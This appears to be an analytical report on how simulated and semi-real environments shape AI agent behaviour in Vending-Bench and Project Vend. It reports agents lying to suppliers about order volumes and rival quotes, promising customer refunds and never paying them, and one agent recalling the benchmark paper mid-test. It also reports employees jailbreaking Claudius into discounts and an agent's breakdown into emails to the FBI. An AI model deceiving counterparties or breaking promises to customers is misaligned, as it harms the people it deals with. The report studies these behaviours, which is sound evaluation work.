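# How the Test Environment Shapes What AI Agents Do in Vending-Bench and Project Vend

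## List which parts of the experiment were real

Vending-Bench and Project Vend are tests in which a language model runs a small shop for weeks or months. The model orders stock, sets prices and answers messages, mostly without human direction. Vending-Bench is a simulation, while Project Vend used a real refrigerator of snacks in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, built the simulation and ran the office shop with Anthropic. People now cite stories from both as evidence of how far an AI can be trusted with a business.

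According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an office shop run by a model called Claudius lost money. Claudius priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, gave one tungsten cube away, and offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When an employee objected that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

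Anthropic speculates that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made Claudius far too willing to grant requests. But Anthropic also reports that its employees are not typical customers, and that they tried to get the agent to misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Claudius might have kept to its prices in a shop where customers didn't haggle for fun. Readers need to know what conditions the agent faced before they can judge how much of its behaviour came from the model.

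### Agents, scaffolds and environments

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, such as one for sending email or changing a price. After each action, the software shows the model the result, and the model chooses its next step. The scaffold is the software around the model, made up of its prompt, tools, memory and the loop. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives information from. In a shop, that means the rules, clock, money, suppliers, customers and staff.

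*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simple scaffold. At each step, the scaffold gives the model the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, and it provides three kinds of note storage for anything older. The supplier, who replies the next morning, is part of the environment rather than the scaffold.

The distinction matters because the scaffold can also cause mistakes. Anthropic attributed many of Claudius's mistakes to it, and expected more careful prompts and a tool for tracking customers to help. An agent that cannot easily look up what it paid for an item is likely to sell it at a loss, whichever model it uses.

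### How the experiments followed one another

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, an investor's profile of the company, lists a founding year of 2023, a team of ten and the aim of building organisations that run without humans in the loop. Backlund told Observer that focusing on failures hides how capable the agents are, and that the founders want to show that capability. The company designs the shops, plays parts in some of them, steps in when things go wrong and writes many of the first-hand accounts. Those accounts are frank about failures, including some of the company's own, but readers still depend largely on Andon Labs and its partners to learn what the company did.

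Vending-Bench came first, in February 2025. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and has to find suppliers, order goods, stock the machine and set prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218. A single human player reached $844 in five hours. Claude's worst result was $476, less than it started with, and in one run the agent broke down and wrote emails to the FBI.

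Project Vend tested the idea in a physical shop for about a month that spring, using Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Customers wrote to Claudius on Slack, an office chat program. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

By late August 2025, the arrangement had spread to seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users, six language models and over $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers phase two. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also worked with two other agents, a chief executive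 called Seymour Cash and a maker of branded merchandise called Clothius. Branches opened in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout and does not clearly separate the phases, so nobody can credit the improvement to the newer models alone.

In November 2025, Andon Labs used lessons from the office machines to update its simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds problems like those the machines had faced: suppliers who quote unreasonable prices or replace an offer with a worse one, late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, can undercut one another or negotiate deals. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra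 led the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard with an average balance of about $15,500 over five runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also lists the scores, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard and does not measure them independently.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, opened to the public in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna found contractors, recruited two full-time workers and chose the stock. By its own estimate, the shop cost roughly $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000. A café in Stockholm with its own agent followed.

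This is close to the path that *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey, treats as normal, with small mock-ups first and live deployment later, as trust in the agent grows. Each step towards realism means giving up some control. Andon Labs can run the same simulated year five times for every new model, whereas Andon Market has one history, with one set of neighbours and employees.

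### The real parts and the built parts

Several of these shops are semi-real experiments, in which some parts of the agent's world are real and others are simulated or staged. The table uses four marks. "Real" means the part exists and has effects outside the experiment. A "coded rule" is ordinary program logic, such as a sales formula. "Language model" means a second model supplies the words or choices. A "human stand-in" is a person who plays a part in the agent's world without the agent knowing. A simulated counterpart is a supplier, customer or worker whose words or choices come from a language model or a formula.

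| Experiment | Money | Goods | Suppliers | Customers | Physical labour | Email | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | coded rule | coded rule | language model | coded rule, using values from a language model | language model | coded rule | coded rule |
| Project Vend, phase one | real | real | human stand-in | real | real | human stand-in | real |
| Project Vend, phase two | real | real | real, with a human check on purchases | real | real | real, after human review | real |
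| Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | coded rule | coded rule | language model | coded rule, plus simulated complaints | coded rule | coded rule | coded rule |
| Andon Market | real | real | real | real | real | real | real |

In the first Vending-Bench, the agent cannot fill the machine itself, so it instructs a sub-agent, a second language model that represents an on-site worker. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent moves the goods with its own tools. Labour in Project Vend counts as real because, according to Claudius's prompt, people at Andon Labs would do physical tasks for an hourly fee. The email tool in phase one could not send real emails. The email entry for phase two is based on Andon Labs' August report, which covers its office machines as a group. In that report, a human reviewer stopped one agent's message to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms. Anthropic withheld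 a payment interface from Claudius so that it had to check with a human before buying anything.

The last row leaves out some of what people did for Luna. The launch post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market* says Andon Labs handed the space to Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", but Petersson acknowledged, in remarks relayed by SFist, that the company signed the lease and helped with permits and other legal matters. Petersson describes such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), yet Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". The table has no column for this backing, which an ordinary shop owner doesn't have.

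### When the environment becomes a confound

All behaviour depends on the environment. A human shopkeeper also behaves differently with honest suppliers than with crooked ones, and we don't discount observations of the shopkeeper for that reason. The dependence is a problem only when the test environment differs from the one the claim is about and the difference changes what the agent does.

Environment fidelity is how closely the test environment matches the situation a claim is about, in the respects that affect behaviour. A confound is a feature of the set-up that could explain a result otherwise credited to the model. An artifact is a behaviour that would disappear or change greatly in a more faithful environment. Calling a behaviour an artifact is saying that a confound does explain it, not only that it could.

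A simulated part of the experiment can still closely resemble the real thing. Claudius's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, but a language model sees only text, so if the staff answered much as a wholesaler would, the pretence may not have affected Claudius's behaviour. The customers were real people with real money, and they may have affected it a great deal. Realism also depends on what kind of shop a claim is about, since Anthropic's lunchroom is an excellent model of a shop for AI researchers but a poor model of a railway station kiosk.

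Low fidelity can make an agent look better or worse. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes a comparison of 31 language models playing users with 451 real participants, in which many of the simulated users were so polite and forgiving that they created an "easy mode". Office pranksters and the cheating suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 could instead make an agent look worse than it would in ordinary trade.

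A simulator can also work exactly as its designers intended and still be unfaithful to the real environment. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how accurately language models predict the response of an environment whose rules exist as program code, and warns that success there needs separate validation before anyone extends it to environments with implicit rules. This warning applies to wholesale trade, which has many implicit rules.

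The best example of a confound that researchers caught comes from a simulated hotel market. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) had language models play buyers and sellers and tested two marketplace rules. One kept private facts, such as the buyer's budget, out of the conversation. The other stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic package. With both rules in force, welfare (the buyer's gain plus the seller's profit) rose by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for the small, medium and large versions of the same model.

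The two groups differed in more than the rules. Sellers under the rules also filled in a different offer form, and their buyers could choose extras one by one, while the other buyers had to take or leave a whole bundle. When Zhu and Chang gave everyone the same form and the same way of choosing, the effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. Only the middle figure is clearly different from zero, and it has the opposite sign to the original. Each buyer had only one conversation per condition, so Zhu and Chang do not conclude that the rules fail. They conclude only that most of the large gain with the smallest model depended on the form and the way of choosing.

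Claudius's discounts easily meet the first condition. Andon Labs found that people tried to fool or jailbreak the agents at the office machines (talk them out of their rules) more than once on most days, and it concedes that this may "sacrifice some realism". The second condition is harder to settle. Anthropic partly attributes the drop in unwise discounts in phase two to customers tiring of pressing for deals, which suggests that the pressure mattered. But it also credits better prompts, and the models had changed too. Andon Labs judged all its agents to be sycophantic, or too eager to please, even though they ran on several models. This suggests a cause that the models share, but the agents also had similar customers.

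Most likely, the model was ready to give in, and the customers determined how often and how far it did. Anthropic describes no run of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the same shop with ordinary buyers. Without that comparison, the customers remain a confound, and it would be too strong to call the discounts an artifact.

### Three kinds of claim

A report on an agent may claim that something happened in a particular run, that the model tends to do it, or that the model would do it in a real business. Each claim needs different evidence, but writers switch between them within a sentence.

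A good trace, meaning the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, is enough to establish what happened. Claudius did offer the discounts, whether or not its customers were realistic.

Showing that an agent tends to behave a certain way requires repeated runs, which are easier to do in simulations than in real shops. Even five runs per model leave wide gaps between the average and worst results, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show. Picking out the most striking run makes the evidence less reliable. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers that the two rules had seemed to help most, with an average gain of 229 units, and ran each case three more times. The average gain fell to 37.6 units, with a margin of error that included zero. Anecdotes about AI shopkeepers are selected in a similar way, because people retell the strangest episodes.

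A forecast about real businesses needs a realistic test as well as repeated runs. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) uses the standard term "predictive validity" for whether a test score predicts performance in actual deployment. Caban cites an experiment with simulated shoppers in which agents' success rates changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the shopper. If replacing one simulated customer with another changes the score that much, replacing simulated customers with real ones could change it too. Anthropic respects this limit in its account of an episode in which Claudius took itself for a human. It declines to conclude from one example that a future economy would be full of agents with identity crises.

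Every entry in the table is real for Andon Market, but the evidence from it still supports some claims better than others. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The headline is a fair description of what happened in that shop that summer. It is weak evidence of a tendency, because it concerns one worker and one decision. It could be completely wrong as a forecast of how an AI manager would treat lateness in a business of its own, because Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted. Without someone to remind it, Luna might have kept the employee.

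## Check the clock, the fees and the way out

In the best-known story from Vending-Bench, Claude tried to report a $2 charge to the FBI. This happened in the first version of the simulation, where software set the time of day, the bills and the end of the run. All three contributed to this, so they need explaining before anyone draws conclusions about Claude from its emails.

### How time and money worked

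In the first Vending-Bench, each tool call advances the clock by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and a separate tool skips to the next day. Every morning the software gives the agent a list of what customers bought and notifies it of new email.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson limited messages rather than days, so a model that used many tools a day covered less time. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, reaching day 222. An agent that bought and sold nothing could pay the fee from its starting $500 for 250 days.

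Under the published rules, only tool calls move the clock, so an agent that replies in plain text uses up messages without advancing the day. No fees fall due and no deliveries arrive. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. For about 1,300 messages, until the run ended, it repeatedly said it was advancing to the next day without doing so.

### The delivery-time trap

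To buy stock, the agent finds a wholesaler through a search tool and emails an order with the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The wholesaler confirms by email, and the agent gets a second email when the goods arrive in storage a few days later. The agent then tells the sub-agent, which stands in for an on-site worker, to move the goods into the machine.

The most common failure began with the confirmation email, which gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were already there, but the simulation could deliver them later in the day. The agent told the sub-agent to restock the machine, the sub-agent found nothing in storage and returned an error, and the agent treated the error as a crisis. It only had to wait for the second email or check the inventory again that afternoon, but agents usually got sidetracked and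 rarely recovered.

The agents went off on different tangents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, checked its inventory once, before the goods came, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its $272.50 and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, cut its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, writing that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

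### The run that ended with the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed too early that its orders had arrived, so it could not fill the machine. It also misread a rule, believing that ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees.

At message 190 the agent searched the web for emergency contacts for a vending machine failure. It was looking for the machine's support team, but the simulation had none. It then wrote to an "Executive Team", asking someone to step in before the business collapsed. At message 245 it sent a final notice of closure, less than a day before its imagined deadline.

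The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the agent $2 a day. The agent mistook the charges for theft. At message 311 it complained to "All Departments" about unauthorised fees, and at message 359 it addressed a report of an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Neither email left the simulation. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode, Petersson confirmed that the agent had no option to stop and that nobody had programmed a reply from the FBI.

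By message 390 the agent had stopped using its tools, and the software automatically sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The agent refused, saying the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI. When the same message came again, the agent replied with a mock entry in a federal crime database, which listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". After the next one, it declared the business impossible under the laws of physics. At message 471 it wrote only a note in brackets describing its own silence. The software was still sending the automatic message some 600 messages later, and the agent's last reply, message 1,076, was blank.

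Neither stopping rule explains why the run ended there. The agent was well short of 2,000 messages, and if its own tally was right, it had enough money to pay the fee for another 238 days. Backlund and Petersson give no other reason.

The score is misleading too. The $476 in the agent's tally matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst result, so this was probably that run. Four other models had lower average scores in the same test, including GPT-4o at $335. An agent that stops moving the clock also stops paying the fee, so it can lose less money by breaking down early and completely than by trading poorly for months.

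### A loop without an exit

Backlund and Petersson built their agent in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page of the framework's documentation, when a model stops calling tools, the framework's general-purpose agent by default sends it a message to proceed, or to call a "submit" tool if the task is complete. Calling that tool ends the run. Developers can rewrite the message or remove the tool. Removing the tool is reasonable in a business simulation, which has no obvious final answer to submit, but it left Claude with no accepted way to stop.

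According to the documentation, a missing tool call is typically an oversight. This was true of o3-mini, which kept trying to use its tools but got the format wrong. Claude had refused on purpose and explained why, but the software sent it the same sentence as before.

The automatic message probably did not set off the breakdown, since it first appears 31 messages after the email to the FBI in the excerpts that Backlund and Petersson print. It does explain the length of what followed, and perhaps some of the strangeness. If the run had ended at the first refusal, the transcript would not include the crime database or the appeal to the laws of physics. One of the Latent Space hosts suggested that repetition made things worse, since the agent kept trying to quit and kept getting charged. The scaffold may have added to this, because the limited history it showed the model must have filled up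 with the agent's own refusals.

The same message also made a recovery possible. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began narrating its situation as a story in which a listless agent reluctantly checks its inbox. By message 1,081, the agent in the story had noticed from the date on an old delivery email that it had arrived after the failed attempt to restock. Gemini told the sub-agent to try again, and sold some goods.

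A stricter stopping rule would have cut off that recovery along with Claude's monologue. *AhaBench* (2026), which includes a simulator modelled on Vending-Bench, ends a run after 20 days without a successful order. That rule would not have stopped the Claude run, which lasted only about 18 simulated days. A rule has to count messages, not days, to stop an agent that no longer uses its tools.

Television coverage left out most of these details. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* attributes the run to Claudius, the agent from Anthropic's office, though it explains that the episode took place in an earlier simulation. In its version, the agent went ten days without sales, shut down the business, noticed the fee and panicked. It omits the late delivery and describes the automatic message as "administrators" telling the AI to continue. Logan Graham, who leads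 the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS that the agent "has a sense of moral responsibility".

The full record suggests that the agent falsely believed it had closed the business, and a charge to a closed account does look like theft. Someone who believed the same thing and got no answer from the company might well report the charge. The agent's mistake was to keep believing this as contrary evidence built up, which has little to do with morality.

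### What happened when the money changed

Backlund and Petersson also tested how much the financial rules mattered. They ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with starting balances of $100, $500 and $2,500, and separately with daily fees of $0, $2 and $5, five times per setting. They compared items sold rather than net worth, because changing the balance or fee directly changes net worth.

Starting with $100, the agent sold far fewer items. That covers 50 days of fees if the agent buys nothing, so it had little time to find a supplier and little money for stock. Starting with $2,500, it sold slightly more, but the runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance.

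With a daily fee of $5, every run ended before day 100. We would expect roughly this from arithmetic alone, because $500 covers exactly 100 days of fees and unsold stock shortens that time. The result shows that the environment can determine how long an agent survives, but it is little evidence of how the agent behaves.

Removing the fee is the more informative change because it did not increase sales. GPT-4o mini seemed to get stuck in loops, skipping to the next day instead of working towards a sale. Backlund and Petersson suggest that it lacked the pressure of a regular cost.

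Without the $2 fee, the agent in the FBI run would have had no charge to report, so it could not have made the same complaint. But it would still have had an empty machine and a false belief about its deliveries, and it might have stalled in a less dramatic way. The experiment cannot show whether this would have happened, because it used a different model and did not change the delivery time, the automatic message or the missing exit.

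### The single human player

The human player used a chat interface with the same tools as the models. They knew nothing about the task beforehand and, like the models, had to work out the rules from the prompt and by trial and error. They haggled with suppliers, stocked a wide range of goods to see what sold, and kept addresses and account numbers in the notes. They sold 344 items and were still making sales when the session ended, but they missed some patterns that Claude found, such as higher sales on certain days.

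The person's five-hour session covered only 67 simulated days, so it ended before the stage when the better models tended to stop making sales. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 and o3-mini's on day 86. We don't know whether a person would still have kept the machine stocked in month five, when they might have been bored.

The comparison is more useful for the delivery trap, which happened early. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days on average, and the FBI run was over in 18. The human kept trading past that stage. Backlund and Petersson don't report whether the human ever tried to restock too soon, so the human may have made the same mistake and recovered, or never made it.

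One player also cannot show how much human results vary. Backlund and Petersson expect them to vary much less than the models' results, partly because the participant, judging their own ability, thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played. *MerchantBench*, a simulation of an online shop, has a firmer baseline because it used several human participants, and its best model earned 27.3% of their average. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human player would make roughly $63,000 a year, but this figure doesn't come from anyone playing.

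### Was it the trap or the model?

One reason to blame the environment is that models from three companies made the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash all misjudged whether a delivery had arrived. Backlund and Petersson found that the models usually failed in the same way, though they reacted differently. The error was easy to make because the email gave a delivery day but no hour, and the agent always started its day before the delivery came.

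Language models may also share a weakness that would produce the same pattern. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related skill. They built 1,864 conversations in which an assistant had already looked something up, varied how much time then passed, and asked people whether the assistant should check again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the models' agreement with people was close to the 50% that random guessing would score on their measure. With timestamps, no model reached 65%.

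Haiku failed in just this way when it checked its inventory once and relied on the result for weeks, though it was out of date within hours. So the fact that several models fell into the trap doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because they would all fall into it whether the test was badly designed or was a fair test of something they are all bad at.

The trap is realistic, because real parcels often arrive in the afternoon of the promised day and a supplier's email often names only the date. An agent that falls into it has shown a weakness that could matter in a real business. The simulation is less realistic in how it responds to the mistake. Claude's agent wrote to a support team, an executive team and the FBI, and none of them replied. In a real business, a worker sent to fetch the goods would probably report that the van hadn't come yet, and a landlord who received a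 notice of closure would answer it, if only to point out that rent was still due.

The model's behavior must still account for much of the outcome, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs followed the same rules and ended very differently. The agent increased its net worth in three of them. In the best run, it tracked its stock and average daily sales throughout and noticed that weekends were busier. In the second-shortest run, it failed to stock the machine properly, but blamed the location and started looking into permits for a new site. Chance differences in suppliers' replies and customers' purchases may have made the runs diverge. Even so, an agent that double-checked its inventory would have been safe in any of them.

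Memory, which is part of the scaffold, is another possible cause. Backlund recalled on the podcast that very full context windows (the text a model can see at once) "crashed the models, sort of". The results in his paper with Petersson offer little support for this. Across nine models, the day the memory filled up had almost no correlation (0.167) with the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, so the amount of text may have played some part.

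On this evidence, the models were responsible for failing to check again, but the environment caused much of what followed. The delivery mistake would probably have happened in a more realistic shop too. The hundreds of messages of legal and cosmic despair probably depended on a business that nobody could close, authorities who never answered and software that gave the agent no way to stop.

### How later models cope

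These results are dated, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. Backlund now says they "crashed out earlier", whereas current models survive the full simulated year "all the time". Recent scores support this for the leading models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 over six runs each. But not every model since the first test has done well. xAI's Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money and ended the year with an average of $35.

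The old and new scores are on different scales. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full year instead of 2,000 messages and counts only the bank balance, while the original also counted unsold stock. Andon Labs has also added reminders, better note-taking tools and a warning in the prompt that the company behind the machine will provide no help or support, which gives the agent less reason to look for a support team. The models survive even though deliveries can now be late by design, which makes arrival dates even less reliable than before. Better models and a better scaffold have probably both helped, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

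Agents still struggle with timing in other tests. *Words to World* (2026) includes tasks in a simulated home, such as running a device for a set period or cancelling a scheduled action that has become unsafe. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of 15 such tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models did so on 8. So current agents may still make timing mistakes in Vending-Bench but avoid disaster by recovering from them.

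Agents may also recognise the test. According to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), while running its machine Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, including the values that determine what customers buy. The paper also describes the late deliveries and how to deal with them.

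## Check the suppliers and customers that software plays

In Vending-Bench, ordinary code ran the clock and charged the fees, but the agent also had to deal with suppliers and customers. When an agent lies to a supplier or threatens one, it is responding to text from another language model, and that text may explain part of what the agent does.

### How the simulation writes a supplier's reply

The first Vending-Bench gives the agent no list of suppliers, so it searches the web for wholesalers near its address and emails them to ask what they stock.

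When the agent emails a wholesaler at a real address, the software produces a reply at the start of the next simulated day. It uses Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look up facts about the firm, such as the products it carries. GPT-4o then uses those facts and what the agent asked to write a reply in the firm's name, without the firm's involvement.

In the *Autonomous Organizations* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson said the prompt for GPT-4o did little more than tell it that it supplied a product and should answer emails accordingly. Nothing in the prompt made the supplier hostile.

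A web search can find a wholesaler's catalogue, but it rarely shows how much the firm would discount its prices for a new customer with one vending machine, or whether it would accept such a small customer. GPT-4o had to make up those details, so its replies were probably more accurate about what a supplier sells than about how it bargains.

GPT-4o also took the test as an agent, and in those runs it wrote both sides of the correspondence. This gave it no obvious advantage, since it finished second from bottom on average.

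### How the formula decides what customers buy

Customers in the first version never speak. Once a day, the software calculates how many of each item they buy, using three values that GPT-4o generated for that item. The reference price is the item's normal price, base sales are the number of units customers would buy at that price, and price elasticity measures how strongly sales react when the agent charges more or less.

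The software takes the percentage difference between the agent's price and the reference price, combines it with the elasticity, and multiplies base sales by the result. Backlund and Petersson describe this step in words and print no equation. One reading of their description is a linear formula:

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price)

In an invented example, an item has base sales of 8 units, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent charges $2.50. The price is 25% above the reference, so customers buy 8 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.25) = 5 units.

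Economists also use a curved version, which raises the ratio of the two prices to the power of the elasticity. Here it would give 5.7 units, close to the linear result. The choice of formula matters when an agent charges far too much. At $3.50, the linear formula gives no sales, while the curved one still gives about 3.5 units.

The software then adjusts the figure for the day of the week, the month and the weather, so a sunny weekend in June brings more sales than a rainy Monday in February. It also raises the figure for a good range of products and lowers it, by at most half, if there are too many. Finally, it adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the stock in the machine.

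Vending-Bench models the effect of price on sales reasonably well. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player, 473 against 344, but ended with less money because it priced them too low, a mistake a real shop could also make.

The formula leaves out everything else that customers do. None of the published steps depends on what happened the day before, so customers don't give up on the machine after finding it empty, and a week of very high prices doesn't reduce sales once prices come back down. Customers also never ask for discounts, so an agent as easily talked into them as Claudius could still do well in this simulation.

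The formula also means that the agent can influence customers only through its prices and stock. It can influence suppliers through what it writes, so any attempt to improve its margins by persuasion has to be aimed at them.

### What Vending-Bench 2 added

Some suppliers in the second version try to cheat the agent by overcharging it or by replacing an attractive offer with a worse one. Andon Labs warns that even honest suppliers will try to get as much as they can from a customer, so an agent that accepts the first quote will overpay.

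Suppliers can now go out of business, and deliveries can arrive late or, according to Epoch AI, fail, so an agent also needs a second supplier and some stock in reserve.

Fraudulent suppliers can have a large effect on the results. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sent them roughly thirty times as much money as Claude Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Both models took the same test, so the fraudsters alone cannot explain the difference.

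Some of Opus 4.8's apparent gullibility may have come from forgetting earlier warnings about suppliers. At its maximum reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it filled its context window more often and the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot things as a result. At a lower reasoning setting, it performed much better overall, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

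Customers can now write to the agent too, but only unhappy ones do, and they want refunds. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of an Andon Labs report, describes a customer called Bonnie who complained about an expired Snickers bar. Claude Opus 4.6 promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. When the agent reviewed its year, it listed refund avoidance among its successes and said this had saved hundreds of dollars.

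A real customer in Bonnie's position could dispute the card payment or complain to the building's owner. The simulated customer could write again, but the agent considered only the time that would take up. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. It paid customers a total of $8.54 over six games in Vending-Bench Arena, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

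Some agents chose to pay and others refused. The simulation barely penalized refusal, but the money saved was too little to determine which agent won.

### Which model plays the suppliers

GPT-4o played the suppliers and customers in the first version of Vending-Bench. Backlund confirmed on Latent Space that the emails and purchases in Vending-Bench 2 are still simulated. In its public description of the benchmark, Andon Labs does not name the model that writes the emails.

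It also does not explain which past emails and orders a supplier can see. For the first version, Backlund and Petersson say that replies are based on facts about the firm and the agent's request, but they do not mention order history or earlier correspondence. A supplier needs the earlier emails to notice that a customer has contradicted them, and it needs sales records to check how much the customer has bought.

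The published exchanges from Vending-Bench 2 suggest that suppliers see at least some of the email thread, because the bargaining runs over several rounds. In an email quoted by the business magazine Inc., Opus 4.6 thanks a vendor for its discounts and then pushes for more. This is weak evidence, because the agent's own emails could have given the supplier enough context to keep bargaining.

It matters which model plays a supplier or customer, because some language models are much easier to fool than others. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, language models have acted as the seller in a real business. In a conference talk, Petersson showed an email from a customer who claimed to have been given a 99% discount and asked how to use it. The café's agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, replied that the customer should mention it to the barista, who could adjust the price. GPT-5.5, which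 later replaced Gemini, refused to give an influencer anything free in return for promotion to a claimed 17,000 followers. A supplier played by Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably be easier to fool than one played by GPT-5.5.

The age of the supplier model could also matter. Backlund said that a benchmark ideally never changes after release, because every change means an expensive rerun of all the models. If Andon Labs has kept the same supplier model since November 2025, each new generation of agents has bargained with a relatively weaker opponent, which would explain some of the rise in scores.

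### When a supplier believes a lie

The main worry about these simulated suppliers is that they may accept claims a real firm would check. If so, lying would be more profitable in the simulation than in real trade. The table gives four cases, the first from Claude World and the others from Andon Labs' September 2026 results.

| Agent | What it told a supplier | What was true | What the supplier did |
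|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It was a loyal customer that ordered 500 or more units a month, exclusively from this supplier | It had also ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order here | Cut its prices by 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Its current supplier charged $1.00 per soda | It was paying $1.35, and that supplier had refused to go down to $1.00 | Matched the false prices |
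| Claude Opus 5.5, in another run | Its last distributor had supplied it for months at the prices listed | It had multiplied the real prices by about 0.79, and the arrangement had lasted about three weeks | Not reported |
| Grok 4.7 | Its other wholesaler charged $2.45 for soft drinks | The price was $2.55, and the agent had only asked for $2.45 | Not reported |

GPT-6 Sol also invented a quote from its current supplier. Andon Labs had not caught a GPT model lying to suppliers before.

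Real suppliers could check some of these claims more easily than others. If a customer claims to be loyal and to buy 500 units a month, a wholesaler can check the volume in its own sales records, but not whether the customer also buys elsewhere. A cautious wholesaler could also tie the discount to future volume, so that a customer who placed only one more order would lose it.

Rival quotes are harder to check because a real wholesaler can't see what a competitor charged, and buyers have long bluffed about it. The wholesaler can ask to see the quote, or judge from its own costs whether anyone could sell at that price. It might also match the price without believing the buyer, because the sale is still profitable. So a simulated supplier that matches a false quote isn't necessarily easier to fool than a person would be.

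The second row of the table comes closest to a comparison. Opus 5.5 asked one supplier for a lower price, and the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it already paid that price, and the second supplier agreed to it. The simulated suppliers evidently don't accept every request. But these were different suppliers, and the second might have accepted $1.00 if Opus 5.5 had just asked.

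An agent can gain considerably from such a lie. If it sold five sodas a day, as in the invented example above, paying $1.00 instead of $1.35 for each would save it $1.75 a day, almost enough to cover the $2 fee. Opus 4.6 may have gained less than you would expect from the 40%, since it placed only one more order with that supplier.

### The choice to lie and the reward for it

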